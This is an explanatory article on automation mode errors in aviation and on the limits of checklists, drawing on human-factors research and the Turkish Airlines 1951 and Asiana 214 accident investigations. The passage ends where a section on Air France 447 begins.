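# When operators misread automation: accidents of the 2010s and the limits of checklists

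## Modes, mode errors and what a checklist does

Human factors is a field that draws on engineering and psychology to study how people work with machines. One of its long-standing subjects is accidents in which the people in charge misunderstood what an automated system was doing or would do next. Between 2009 and 2019, such accidents happened in airliners, on the bridge of a US Navy destroyer, in a hospital's ordering software and in a car with driver assistance switched on. A common remedy was a better procedure or a checklist. Whether that remedy can work depends on what went wrong. To judge this, a reader needs a few terms, a rough knowledge of how an airliner flies itself, and an account of what a checklist gets people to do.

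### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a machine setting that determines how the machine responds to the same input or situation. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) uses the universal remote control as a household example. Someone presses the power button to turn on the DVD player, but the television goes off because the remote is in TV mode. This is a mode error, an action that is right for the mode the person believes is active but wrong for the mode that is active. Some users, including pilots, had grown so tired of these errors that they went back to using a separate remote for each device.

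Everyone in that story knew how to use the remote, and the remote worked. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats a mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine. Such an error requires both a user who has lost track of the setting and a device on which the same input has different effects in different settings.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, pointed out that newer cockpit automation could change mode without a pilot touching anything, either on reaching a programmed altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, used the term mode awareness for a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate such behaviour. They published a version of the argument in 1995 as *How in the World Did We Ever Get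 into That Mode?* They also noticed that the operator of a system that can run by itself from takeoff to landing can make an error just by failing to step in, whereas the user of a word processor has to do something wrong before anything bad happens.

### How an airliner flies itself

Several of the best-documented cases come from aviation and involve a few pieces of equipment. The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to keep the aircraft to targets the pilots have chosen, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. The pilots dial those targets into a panel in front of them or program them into the flight management system, the computer that holds the planned route.

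The autothrottle (Airbus calls its version autothrust) controls engine power. In some modes it holds a chosen speed. In others it holds a fixed level of thrust or leaves the thrust levers where they are, and the speed then depends on how high the nose is pointing, which the autopilot or the pilot controls. So a pilot who knows the autothrottle is on can't conclude from this that anything is holding the speed.

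The flight director is a set of guidance bars on the primary flight display, the main screen in front of each pilot. The bars show the pitch and bank that would bring the aircraft to its targets, but the autopilot or the pilot has to do the steering.

A wing produces lift only while the air meets it at a moderate angle, called the angle of attack. Beyond a critical angle, the airflow separates from the upper surface and the wing loses much of its lift. This is a stall, and it has nothing to do with an engine stopping. Stalls are more likely in slow flight, because a slow wing needs a larger angle to carry the same weight. To recover, the pilot lowers the nose, which loses height, so a plane that stalls close to the ground may not have enough height to recover. The stall warning comes on before the wing reaches the critical angle. On many aircraft types a motor called the stick shaker shakes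 the control column, and on others the crew hears a horn or a synthetic voice.

Two pilots share the work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft, by hand or through the automation. The pilot monitoring watches, checks, and handles other tasks such as the radio. Either the captain or the first officer can take either role. They keep each other informed through callouts, which are required spoken statements of a value, a limit or a mode change. This arrangement is meant to trap errors, which means catching and correcting them before they have consequences.

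### Losing track of the mode

Pilots learn which mode is active from the mode annunciation, the display or sound that tells the operator. In the arrangement that Flight Safety Foundation (2008) described, the annunciations were lamps on the flight control panel and short green and white texts on the primary flight displays. Early automation had few modes and could show them all in one place. Sarter and Woods observed that by the early 1990s pilots had at least five ways to change altitude, and the indications were spread over several displays. A competent pilot doesn't need to watch these texts for a whole flight, because he predicts when a change is due and looks then. But a change he did not predict comes when he has no reason to look.

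Sarter and Woods traced the 1990 crash of an Airbus airliner at Bangalore to this pattern. During the approach, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Normally, the pilot must also pull the knob to put the aircraft into "open descent" mode. But the aircraft had come within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered before, which put the automation into its altitude acquisition phase, and during that phase entering a lower altitude was enough to trigger open descent. In that mode, the engines go to idle and the aircraft keeps its speed by pointing its nose down, disregarding any programmed altitude limits. The aircraft sank far too fast, and the crew found out ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods inferred that the pilot could not have known how close he was to the earlier altitude, and so had no reason to expect a new mode or to check for one.

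Sarter and Woods also tested twenty airline pilots on a part-task simulator, which reproduces some of a cockpit's functions. They planted events in the simulated mission to show how well each pilot followed the automation. During an aborted takeoff, 65% of the pilots did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it to get full manual control. Some of these (15%) could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing. They had the knowledge but did not use it in time, a condition the researchers called inert knowledge. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them explained that he had been following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

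That last pilot is only one case, in a scenario designed to be awkward, but he shows how a procedure can lead a person to the right action even when their understanding is wrong. This depended on somebody having written a procedure for that event.

### Surprise and the mental model

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. For *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incidents that crews report voluntarily, for reports from 2012 that mentioned cockpit automation. Of the 558 reports they found, 234 described an automation surprise. In 149 of the 234, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, compared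 with 13% in cruise. Pilots' own actions set off 140 of the 213 surprises whose origin the researchers could determine, though in 73 of those 140 the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. Because the reports are voluntary, they do not give a rate per flight, but they show that automation surprises are ordinary and usually end without damage.

Trippe and Mauro explain surprise in terms of the operator's mental model, his understanding of how the system behaves and what state it is in. In their account, when automation surprises a pilot, either his model or the information he fed into it was wrong, though researchers still disagree about how much a faulty model explains. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tried to measure the quality of pilots' models directly. They gave 202 airline pilots short written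 accounts of a system that had done something unexpected while working normally, asked them to explain why it had happened, and got 178 usable answers.

The results varied with the kind of automation. When an aircraft overshot the radio beam that lines it up with the runway, which can happen for the same reasons when a pilot is flying by hand, 83% of pilots gave only sound explanations. The figure was 49% for an altitude capture problem similar to the Bangalore trap, and 21% when the flight management system missed a height restriction during a programmed descent. Captains, who averaged about 10,900 flying hours, did no better than first officers with about 2,400. Because the study was a questionnaire, and some scenarios may not have applied to the aircraft a given pilot flew, the percentages are probably a poor guide to any one cockpit. Those limits less easily explain why the more experienced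 pilots did no better.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, examines why people end up supervising machines they only partly understand. Human-factors researchers have cited it ever since. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

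Monitoring automation and taking over from it are both harder than they sound. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display where very little happens effectively for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires practised skill, which decays in someone who only watches. An operator controlling the process by hand also builds up a detailed sense of its current state, which someone who steps in suddenly lacks. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control.

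Bainbridge was sceptical of written instructions as a solution. Operating procedures cannot cover every possibility, so designers count on the operator to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then "put them in the system to provide intelligence". She also doubted the value of requiring the operator to keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that procedures and training aim to reduce the variability of human performance, yet few of them would work if people did not adapt.

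### How checklists work

Airlines use two kinds of checklist. A normal checklist is a short list that crews use in routine operation, for example before takeoff or landing, to confirm that they have done the required actions. A non-normal checklist gives the steps for a named fault or emergency, which the crew must first recognise.

There are also two ways to go through a checklist. In "do, then confirm", the pilots set up the aircraft from memory in a practised order, then stop and check the result against the list. In "read, then do", one pilot reads each step and someone carries it out before they go on to the next. Airline crews mostly use the first way for normal checklists and the second for non-normal ones, because pilots don't see rare failures often enough to rely on memory. Many normal checklists also use challenge and response, in which one pilot reads out an item, such as "landing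 gear", and the other looks at the indicator and says what it shows.

Some emergencies leave no time to read a checklist, so pilots must do certain steps, called memory items, from memory before they open it. When a cabin loses pressure, for example, they put on their oxygen masks first. Bainbridge had described the same method in process plants, where overlearned responses could "buy time". She said it required frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough understanding of the possible failures to be sure that the drilled responses cover all of them.

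Crews run a normal checklist at a set point in the flight, whether or not they suspect trouble. But it confirms the aircraft's state only at the moment of reading, and while landing gear stays where the pilots put it, a mode can change a minute later. A non-normal checklist requires at least a rough diagnosis first, so a crew that doesn't realize it has misread a mode has no reason to look one up.

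Much of the thinking on designing normal checklists goes back to *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), which Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener wrote for NASA. Two American airliners had crashed in 1987 and 1988 after their crews tried to take off without extending the flaps, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. Both crews' checklists included the flaps. Degani and Wiener interviewed pilots and watched crews at work. They identified two layers of protection in the do-then-confirm method. The list backs up the pilot's memory, and each pilot backs up the other. Both layers weaken with routine. A pilot who has found the flaps set on a thousand flights may answer "set" without really looking.

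Their recommendations follow from that:

- The answer should be the actual value or position, for instance the flap angle, and never just "set" or "checked".
- Pilots should touch or point to the control as they answer.
- The most critical items should come near the start of the list, before an interruption can cut it short.
- A long list should be broken into short ones, in an order that follows the layout of the cockpit.
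- The last item should be a spoken statement that the checklist is complete.

The surgeon Atul Gawande brought these ideas to a general audience in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009). He had led the World Health Organization's work on a checklist for operating theatres, and for the book he visited Boeing to learn how its specialists write theirs. The labels "do-confirm" and "read-do" became familiar outside aviation largely through him. Hospitals widely adopted surgical checklists, but later trials did not always reproduce the early results. Gawande was mainly concerned with competent people skipping steps they know about, which is a different failure from acting on a wrong belief about the machine.

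### Who wrote the accounts, and what to ask of them

Four groups produced most of what the public knows about the accidents of the 2010s. Of these, official investigation boards had the best access to recorders, wreckage and surviving crew. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigates ship and road accidents, works on the same principle, and US law bars its conclusions about cause from evidence in damages suits. So when a board lists a pilot's action among the causes, it is not finding the pilot legally at fault, although newspapers tend to report it that way.

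Courts decide who is liable from the evidence that the opposing parties bring. Journalists interviewed people whom the investigation boards did not, and sometimes obtained company documents before the boards did. Human-factors researchers mostly reread the boards' reports and compared them. *Perspectives on Human Error* warns that people attribute a failure to the individual closest to it, assuming that the system around that individual worked as designed, and that the search for causes then tends to stop. Boards, courts, journalists and researchers can all have this habit.

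Four questions guard against stopping early, and they make an overdose comparable with a collision at sea:

1. What was the machine doing? This includes the active mode and how the machine came to be in it.
2. What did the operators believe it was doing? The evidence may be a voice recording, an interview or, as at Bangalore, only an inference from what they did.
3. What did the displays show? A correct indication in an unlikely place is a different problem from a missing or false one.
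4. Which procedure existed, and where did it fail? There may have been none for the situation, or the crew may never have begun it, or they may have carried it out in full without its catching the error.

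## Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214: crews who believed the autothrottle was holding their speed

Turkish Airlines 1951, a Boeing 737, crashed in a field short of the runway at Amsterdam in February 2009. Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, struck the sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013. Both crews had been too high on the approach and wanted idle thrust temporarily. They had the autothrottle on and expected it to increase thrust when the speed fell to the value they had selected, but it did not. This happened on the 777 even though it had no fault, whereas the 737 had a faulty sensor.

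### Amsterdam: why idle thrust looked normal

Turkish Airlines flight 1951 left Istanbul on 25 February 2009 with 128 passengers and seven crew. The first officer, the pilot flying, had flown about 4,000 hours in the Turkish air force, but this was only his 17th airline flight under supervision and his first to Amsterdam. The captain was his instructor and the pilot monitoring. A third pilot sat behind them as safety pilot, to speak up if the other two missed something.

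A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. The 737-800 has two, and its autothrottle reads the left one unless that one is flagged as failed. The Dutch Safety Board, in *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010), traced the accident to the left altimeter, which began giving false heights as the aircraft climbed out of Istanbul. The investigators never found out why. The altimeter did not register the false readings as errors, so no warning flag appeared and the autothrottle kept using them.

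The crew had some evidence of trouble. During the descent, the captain's screen showed a height of minus 8 feet. The landing gear warning, which is meant to sound when an aircraft is about to land with its wheels up, came on several times, starting above 8,000 feet. The captain remarked "radio altimeter". The first officer's screen took its height from the right-hand altimeter and was correct.

The Board concluded that the crew could not have known which other systems were using the false reading. In an automatic landing, the 737's autothrottle enters a mode called retard flare just before touchdown, closing the throttles and keeping them closed while the autopilot raises the nose. The mode requires four conditions: a radio height below 27 feet, flaps extended beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle in a speed-holding mode, and the aircraft neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or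 descending to one. By the time flight 1951 was level at 2,000 feet with its flaps at 15, it met all but the last condition.

Air traffic control then put the aircraft in a position that required idle thrust. Aircraft normally meet the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads down to the runway, from below. The controller's heading brought flight 1951 onto the runway's centreline about 5.5 nautical miles out at 2,000 feet, above the beam, so the crew had to lose height and speed together. Under the Dutch rules, controllers should have offered the crew such a short approach and cleared them to a lower altitude. More than half the approaches to this runway were equally short, and controllers normally did neither. Shortly after 10:24 the crew set the autopilot to descend at 1,400 feet per minute. That ended the altitude hold, and the throttles closed while the aircraft was flying at about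 168 knots, nearly 2,000 feet up.

For the next 70 seconds, idle was the right thrust setting. Sidney Dekker (2009) based his explanation on this in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch investigation. The aircraft descended, caught the beam and slowed, as the crew intended. The mode annunciation seemed consistent with this, since the autothrottle's window read RETARD. Two different modes on a 737 produce that word, and nothing in the window distinguishes them. One closes the throttles for a descent and then normally passes into another mode that guards against low speed. The other, retard flare, does not hold any speed.

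A pilot who knew the system very well might still have caught the difference. In the kind of descent the crew had selected, the window should have read MCP SPD, meaning that the autothrottle is holding the speed dialled into the panel. Dekker thought a pilot on his 17th leg was unlikely to recall this. His explanation applies less well to the captain, who had close to 11,000 hours on the 737.

### The last minute of flight 1951

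The aircraft intercepted the glide path at about 1,300 feet and 169 knots, and the captain called out 1,000 feet soon after. At 10:25:10, about 900 feet up, the crew extended the flaps to 40 for landing and then selected the landing speed of 144 knots. At 10:25:17 the captain began to read the landing checklist.

Six seconds later, at 750 feet, the speed fell below 144 knots. A working autothrottle would have opened the throttles. The autopilot had the correct height from the other altimeter and was still following the beam, but it had to raise the nose further to do so as the aircraft slowed. At 126 knots the frame around the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash. The captain called out 500 feet, the first officer asked for the landing lights, and the captain told the safety pilot to warn the cabin crew, the last item on the checklist. By then the speed was about 110 knots.

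The stick shaker went off at 10:25:47, at 460 feet and 107 knots, 24 seconds after the speed had dropped below its target. The first officer immediately pushed the control column and the throttles forward. The captain then took over the controls, which probably interrupted the first officer, and the autothrottle, still in retard flare mode, pulled the half-open throttles back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected it three seconds after the warning began, but the throttles stayed at idle. Nine seconds after the warning, someone pushed them fully forward. By then the wing had stalled, and the aircraft was only about 350 feet above the ground. It hit the ground 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. All three pilots, a flight attendant and five passengers died.

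According to the Dutch Safety Board, an immediate and correct recovery would have kept the aircraft flying. European rules required pilots to practise that recovery only when they first qualified on an aircraft type, on the assumption that normal monitoring would keep them from needing it. The first officer, who had qualified recently, reacted quickly, but the captain may not have practised the recovery for years.

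### The landing checklist and the 1,000-foot rule

Airlines expect an approach to be stabilised by a fixed height, meaning that the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed, with its flaps set and suitable thrust, and the crew has finished its preparations. Otherwise, the pilots must go around, abandoning the landing and climbing away. Turkish Airlines set the height at 1,000 feet in poor visibility, which the crew had that morning, and at 500 feet in good visibility.

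Flight 1951 failed this test at 1,000 feet because the flaps were not yet at their landing setting and nobody had started the checklist. The captain called the height as required, but nobody acted on the call, and the same thing happened at 500 feet. A go-around at 1,000 feet would have been right whatever the crew believed about the autothrottle, and they would have had much more height and speed than when the stick shaker started.

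The checklist made matters worse. The crew ran it late, during the 24 seconds when the speed was falling, and the pilot monitoring, whose job included watching the speed, was reading it aloud while also teaching. The safety pilot, who might have covered for him, was passing messages to and from the cabin. All three men were doing something the procedures asked of them, and the crew reached the last item on the checklist just before the stall warning.

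The Board wrote that the crew was working under pressure. Dekker found no persuasive basis for calling the approach rushed, because the landing gear was down and the flaps were at 15 before the aircraft reached the centreline, and only the final flap setting and the checklist remained after it caught the glide path. This disagreement matters little for the stabilised-approach rule, because the rule depends on lateness and a crew can run late without hurrying.

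The Board and Dekker disagreed more deeply about monitoring. The Board listed a failure to monitor airspeed and nose attitude among the causes. AeroSafety World (2010), a Flight Safety Foundation magazine, likewise opened its summary by saying the pilots "did not heed indications" of falling speed. Dekker argued that they would have had to notice something that did not happen. The aircraft had been slowing since it caught the glide path, as they wished, and at 144 knots it kept slowing. The annunciation read RETARD throughout. People are poor at detecting the absence of a change, especially when they have no reason to expect a problem. After the accident, Boeing advised crews to watch the automation more closely and step in sooner. Dekker objected that this advice ran against decades of research and left in place a design in which one failed sensor could start the same sequence.

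His argument explains the first seconds after the speed fell below 144 knots better than the final seconds, when the speed indicator was flashing and the nose was far too high. It is still hard to call the crew unusually careless, because Dekker found that the airline's training and its pilots' adherence to procedure at least matched the industry standard.

He also suggested, less convincingly, that the crew may have set up the cockpit to shield the automation from the bad altimeter, since the right autopilot was flying and had its own altimeter. The crew did not know that the autothrottle takes its height from the left side whichever autopilot is on, because this information was not in Boeing's pilot documentation. But Turkish Airlines used the right autopilot whenever the first officer flew, and it had been on since Turkey. A few minutes before the crash the crew also tried to engage the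 left autopilot, which they would probably not have done if they were avoiding the left altimeter.

Dekker finished his study in July 2009, ten months before the official report appeared. The Board made the study public more than ten years later, in response to a January 2020 New York Times article, as members of an aviation forum noted at the time in the thread *Turkish Airlines B737 crashes in Schiphol Amsterdam*. Readers of the 2010 report therefore saw its criticism of the pilots without the fullest case in their defence, although the report did fault Boeing for not warning pilots about the altimeter.

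### A fault without a checklist

Crews and mechanics consult Boeing's Dispatch Deviation Guide before a flight when some item is already broken. Since 2004 the guide had included a warning that if a radio altimeter was out of order, pilots must not use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for approach and landing. A week after the accident, the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing whether the same should apply when an altimeter failed in the air.

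Boeing declined to write a non-normal checklist for this failure. It replied that such a checklist must start from a failure the crew can readily identify, and this one had set off no alert or flag. The right response could also depend on which altimeter was wrong and on the aircraft's equipment, which could vary even within one airline's fleet. Switching systems off in flight would also take away functions the crew might need.

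The first reason is sound as a general rule, but it does not fit flight 1951 well. Just over a minute before the stick shaker went off, the safety pilot remarked that they had a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agreed. The crew had identified the fault but did not know that the left altimeter governs the autothrottle. The Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place for this information, but held that Boeing should have told pilots in 2004, for instance in a bulletin to the operations manual.

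Boeing had reason to know of the danger before the accident. Turkish Airlines had been complaining about radio altimeters since 2001, and in 2004 a Boeing safety panel discussed two flights on which negative readings had triggered retard flare, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The panel decided this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to intervene. Few cases were known, partly because crews did not always report them. Two similar incidents occurred shortly before the accident, but the crews did not report them because the problem did not recur on the return flight. In 2008, cockpit crews sent the airline's safety department 550 reports, none of which mentioned the altimeters.

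### San Francisco: a climb, closed throttles and a mode called HOLD

Asiana Airlines flight 214 arrived from Seoul on a clear morning, 6 July 2013, with 291 passengers and 16 crew. The pilot flying was a captain still training on the 777. The pilot monitoring was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer watched from behind. The runway's glide path transmitter was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye, using lights beside the runway that turn from white to red as an aircraft sinks too low. The trainee had never done this outside a simulator and told investigators he found it very stressful.

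The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), its report AAR-14/01, described how he switched off his own speed control without knowing it:

1. The crew accepted an instruction to keep 180 knots until 5 nautical miles from the runway, and did not descend fast enough meanwhile. At 5 miles they were well above the proper path.
2. To get down faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change. It takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel, closing the throttles if that is lower and adding power if it is higher. The panel was set to 3,000 feet, the height for a go-around, and the aircraft was already below that. It began to climb.
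3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. In flight level change, this puts the autothrottle in HOLD, a mode in which the throttles stay wherever the pilot leaves them. The autothrottle was still on but no longer controlled speed.
4. He pitched the nose down, and the descent steepened.

In the second step, as at Bangalore, an altitude entered earlier determined what the automation did next. William Bramble of the NTSB, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, pointed out that the pilot had set the 3,000 feet himself less than a minute before and had apparently forgotten it. The third step was a mode error in the strict sense. In its speed mode, the autothrottle would have restored power by itself at 137 knots, the approach speed.

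Because of a small slip, the crew then missed a chance to restore the autothrottle's speed control by accident. On some approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at the same moment returns the autothrottle to its speed mode. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation to its board meeting, showed that the pilot flying called for "flight director off", but the two switches were never off together. If they had been, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots, and quite possibly nobody on board would have known that it had stopped controlling speed.

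The autopilot had been off for 82 seconds when the aircraft hit the wall. AeroInside's *Asiana B772 at San Francisco on Jul 6th 2013, touched down short* gives the following sequence from early readings of the flight recorder:

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | State of the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 1,600 | | Pilot disconnects the autopilot |
| 73 | 1,400 | 170 | Throttles at idle |
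| 54 | 1,000 | 149 | Throttles at idle |
| 34 | 500 | 134 | Height of Asiana's stabilised-approach check |
| 16 | 200 | 118 | Crew becoming aware that they are low and slow |
| 8 | 125 | 112 | Throttles forward |
| 3 | | 103 | Lowest speed |

The final report differs in detail. It lists the speed at 500 feet as the intended 137 knots and places the start of the go-around below 100 feet. The instructor called "speed" at about 90 feet and added full go-around thrust, but engines take several seconds to build power from idle. The stick shaker started at 46 feet, and he called for a go-around at 29 feet. The main wheels and the tail struck the seawall. Three passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries.

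Roger Cox, who led the NTSB's work on how the crew operated the aircraft, wrote in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* (2014) that all three pilots told investigators they had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and keep the selected speed. The 777's autothrottle has a feature called wakeup that engages it automatically when the speed has been too low for one second. With the flaps set for landing, the threshold was 8 knots below the reference speed, so it was 124 knots on this flight. But wakeup does not work in HOLD, because the autothrottle already counts as engaged. Boeing had added HOLD so that a pilot could adjust the thrust by hand without disconnecting the system.

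The NTSB named four things as the probable cause: the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended switching-off of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and the delay in going around. It listed five contributing causes:

- The autothrottle and autopilot were complex, and Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described them inadequately, which made a mode error more likely.
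- The pilots did not follow the standard way of communicating about these systems.
- The pilot flying had too little training in planning and flying visual approaches.
- The instructor supervised him inadequately.
- The crew was tired.

### Would the existing callouts have saved the Asiana flight?

*B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, a digest of the full NTSB report, quotes the rules in Asiana's pilot manual for catching mode errors. Whoever changed a mode had to announce it, the other pilot had to confirm it, and the pilot monitoring had to call out every change in the annunciations. On flight 214 the pilot flying said nothing when he selected flight level change, and the instructor, who was setting the flaps, did not notice. Nobody called out the autothrottle's change to HOLD either, though it appeared in green on the display in front of each pilot.

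The first callout the crew omitted was for flight level change, a mode Boeing's training manual advised against using late in an approach. If the instructor had heard it, he might have objected, or at least checked what the aircraft was doing and why. The NTSB thought the missing callout was the likely reason he didn't know the mode was active. The callout could therefore plausibly have saved the flight, but only if an instructor who was new to the job had reacted within a few seconds.

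It is less clear that a callout of HOLD would have helped, because it gives only the mode's name and this crew misunderstood what the mode did. A pilot who believes that the autothrottle will wake up if the speed gets too low can hear "hold", confirm it correctly and still believe that. Cox reported that many of the 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know that the autothrottle does not wake up in HOLD. Boeing's operations manual was unclear about this, the training slides left it out, and the simulator session that demonstrated wakeup did not show when it fails to work. FlightGlobal reported that Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, cited the head of training at a large 777 operator, who did not think the point "was widely known at all".

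Asiana conceded that its pilots had failed to monitor their speed but argued, as KQED reported, that they had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough. Boeing replied that "numerous cues" had alerted the crew, according to the aviation news service AIN (2014). The crew did have many cues. Throttles on a Boeing move with the engine power, so a pilot with a hand on them could have felt that they were all the way back. It was a sunny day, the lights beside the runway had turned red, and Cox counted 28 seconds from when the speed first fell below 137 knots to when the throttles went forward.

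The defence based on the manuals is also weakened because the pilot flying had been taught about the exception. His instructor at Asiana had run into it several times and taught it to his students. The pilot had heard the fact but did not use it, much like the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator who could explain a mode afterwards but had not acted on it. Boeing and the airline could have written the manual better, and a clear entry might have reached the instructor and the observer on board, but it would not necessarily have come to mind at 1,500 feet during a stressful approach.

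Asiana's rule was to go around if the approach was not stabilised by 500 feet. At that height the airspeed had just reached its target and the aircraft was only slightly above the proper path, so two of the most obvious indications looked right. The Flight Safety Foundation called them deceptive. But the throttles were at idle, and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet per minute when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Either the throttle position or the sink rate was enough to require a go-around, and a crew could see both without knowing anything about HOLD. According to the NTSB's presentation, the pilots made no 500-foot callouts. Cox judged that pushing the power up to the normal approach setting at that point would have been enough for a safe landing.

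So the existing procedures could have saved the flight, and the stabilised-approach check would have done it more reliably than the mode callouts. But procedures only help if crews follow them, and crews omit callouts on ordinary flights too. The Asiana crew were also tired, and for a time each seems to have been unsure who should act. They noticed the low speed at about 200 feet, and the NTSB blamed their delay in starting the go-around on surprise, non-standard communication and role confusion. Jim Moore, of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reported from the investigation that going around nine seconds sooner could have been enough.

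### What the regulators had already noticed

Regulators had encountered the HOLD exception three years before the crash, on the Boeing 787, whose autothrottle works in the same way. During a flight in 2010, a test pilot of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) saw the speed decaying, waited for the autothrottle to wake up, and then added thrust himself. He later told investigators that he had not understood the feature either, Sumwalt told FlightGlobal. In 2011, according to Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change*, the FAA urged Boeing to make wakeup available in all modes on the 787. European regulators flew the 787 that May and noted that, although certification did not require the feature, pilots might find its absence in some modes inconsistent.

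Boeing kept the design, and the FAA settled for requiring the 787's flight manual to warn that in HOLD the autothrottle "will not wake up even during large deviations from target speed". *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* recounts that the 777's manual contained no similar text, although the autothrottle behaved identically. A specialist test pilot had also misread the system. This is strong evidence that the manuals were inadequate, but weaker evidence that a warning would have been enough, because nobody tested whether 787 pilots who had read theirs behaved any differently.

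### A broken machine and a working one

A checklist could at least have been written for the failure on flight 1951, but flight 214 had no failure to prompt a non-normal checklist. The Turkish crew also did little to cause their situation. They set up a normal descent, and a false reading put the autothrottle into a landing mode. The Asiana pilot put the autothrottle in HOLD himself, in response to a climb he had also caused.

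Yet the two approaches would have looked much alike to the pilots. In each case the annunciation was accurate and in its usual place, but a pilot with the wrong mental model could read it without realizing that he had to control the speed himself. The pilots wanted idle thrust until the speed fell to its target, so the first sign of trouble was that the thrust then stayed at idle. Fixing the altimeter would have prevented the Amsterdam accident but not the San Francisco one. A low-speed alarm that sounded early enough on approach might have helped both crews. The 777 had a low-speed alert, but its designers had meant it for cruise, and it did not allow for an aircraft near the ground with idling engines.

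### Changes since the accidents

Part of the technical fix for the 737 predated the accident. Dekker noted that the autothrottle on aircraft of this generation from before 2005 did not compare its altimeter reading with the other altimeter's, which implies that later versions did. The Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing to make the altimeters more reliable. It also asked the American and European regulators to have the autothrottle's response to false height readings corrected and to assess an audible low-speed warning.

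The FAA did order a better warning for the 737's autothrottle, but it was meant to alert pilots when the autothrottle disconnects. *Claims Journal's Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn't Understand to Idle (2013)* describes the background, a British investigation of a 737 whose crew had missed a disconnect. The investigators surveyed more than 2,300 flights and found that in 2.5% of them the disconnect warning had lasted more than nine seconds, a sign that the pilots had not noticed it. The improved warning would not have activated as the speed fell over Amsterdam and San Francisco, because the autothrottle was engaged on both flights.

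Training changed more clearly. In 2013 the FAA revised its airline training rules to require more manoeuvres flown by hand, including slow flight and recovery from stalls, and gave US carriers until March 2019 to comply. The new rules cover much of what the Dutch investigators had asked for after the captain's late recovery, but they bind only US airlines. Asiana had preferred as much automation as possible, and one of its simulator instructors called manual flying a "big scare for everybody". The NTSB told the airline to let its pilots fly manually more often, in training and on ordinary flights.

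The NTSB issued 27 recommendations. One, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News* (2014), was to require better 777 training on autothrottle modes and the logic of automatic engagement. It is uncertain how widely pilots have learned that lesson. Four years after the crash, an aviation writer riding in the cockpit of an American airline's 777 asked the captain whether the autothrottle would engage automatically if it was in HOLD with the engines at idle, and the captain answered incorrectly.

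## Air France 447: the right procedure existed and was never started

Unlike the Turkish and Asiana crews, the crew of Air France flight 447 had a non-normal checklist that fitted their situation. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when it lost its airspeed readings at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. Airbus had written a procedure for this fault, Air France had adapted it for its own manual, and all three pilots had practised it in a simulator within the previous fifteen months. None of them called for it. The aircraft stalled about a minute after the readings failed and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 216 passengers and 12 crew died.

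Search teams found the wreckage in April 2011, 3,900 metres down, and raised both flight recorders a month later. France's accident investigation authority, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), used them to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The recordings show what the aircraft did, how the pilots moved the controls and what they said, but they give less complete evidence of what the pilots saw. The data recorder stored the speed on the left-hand display and on the standby instrument, but not the speed on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot flying. Investigators had to work that out from other data, and for some seconds they could only give a range.

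### Two copilots, three probes and a control law

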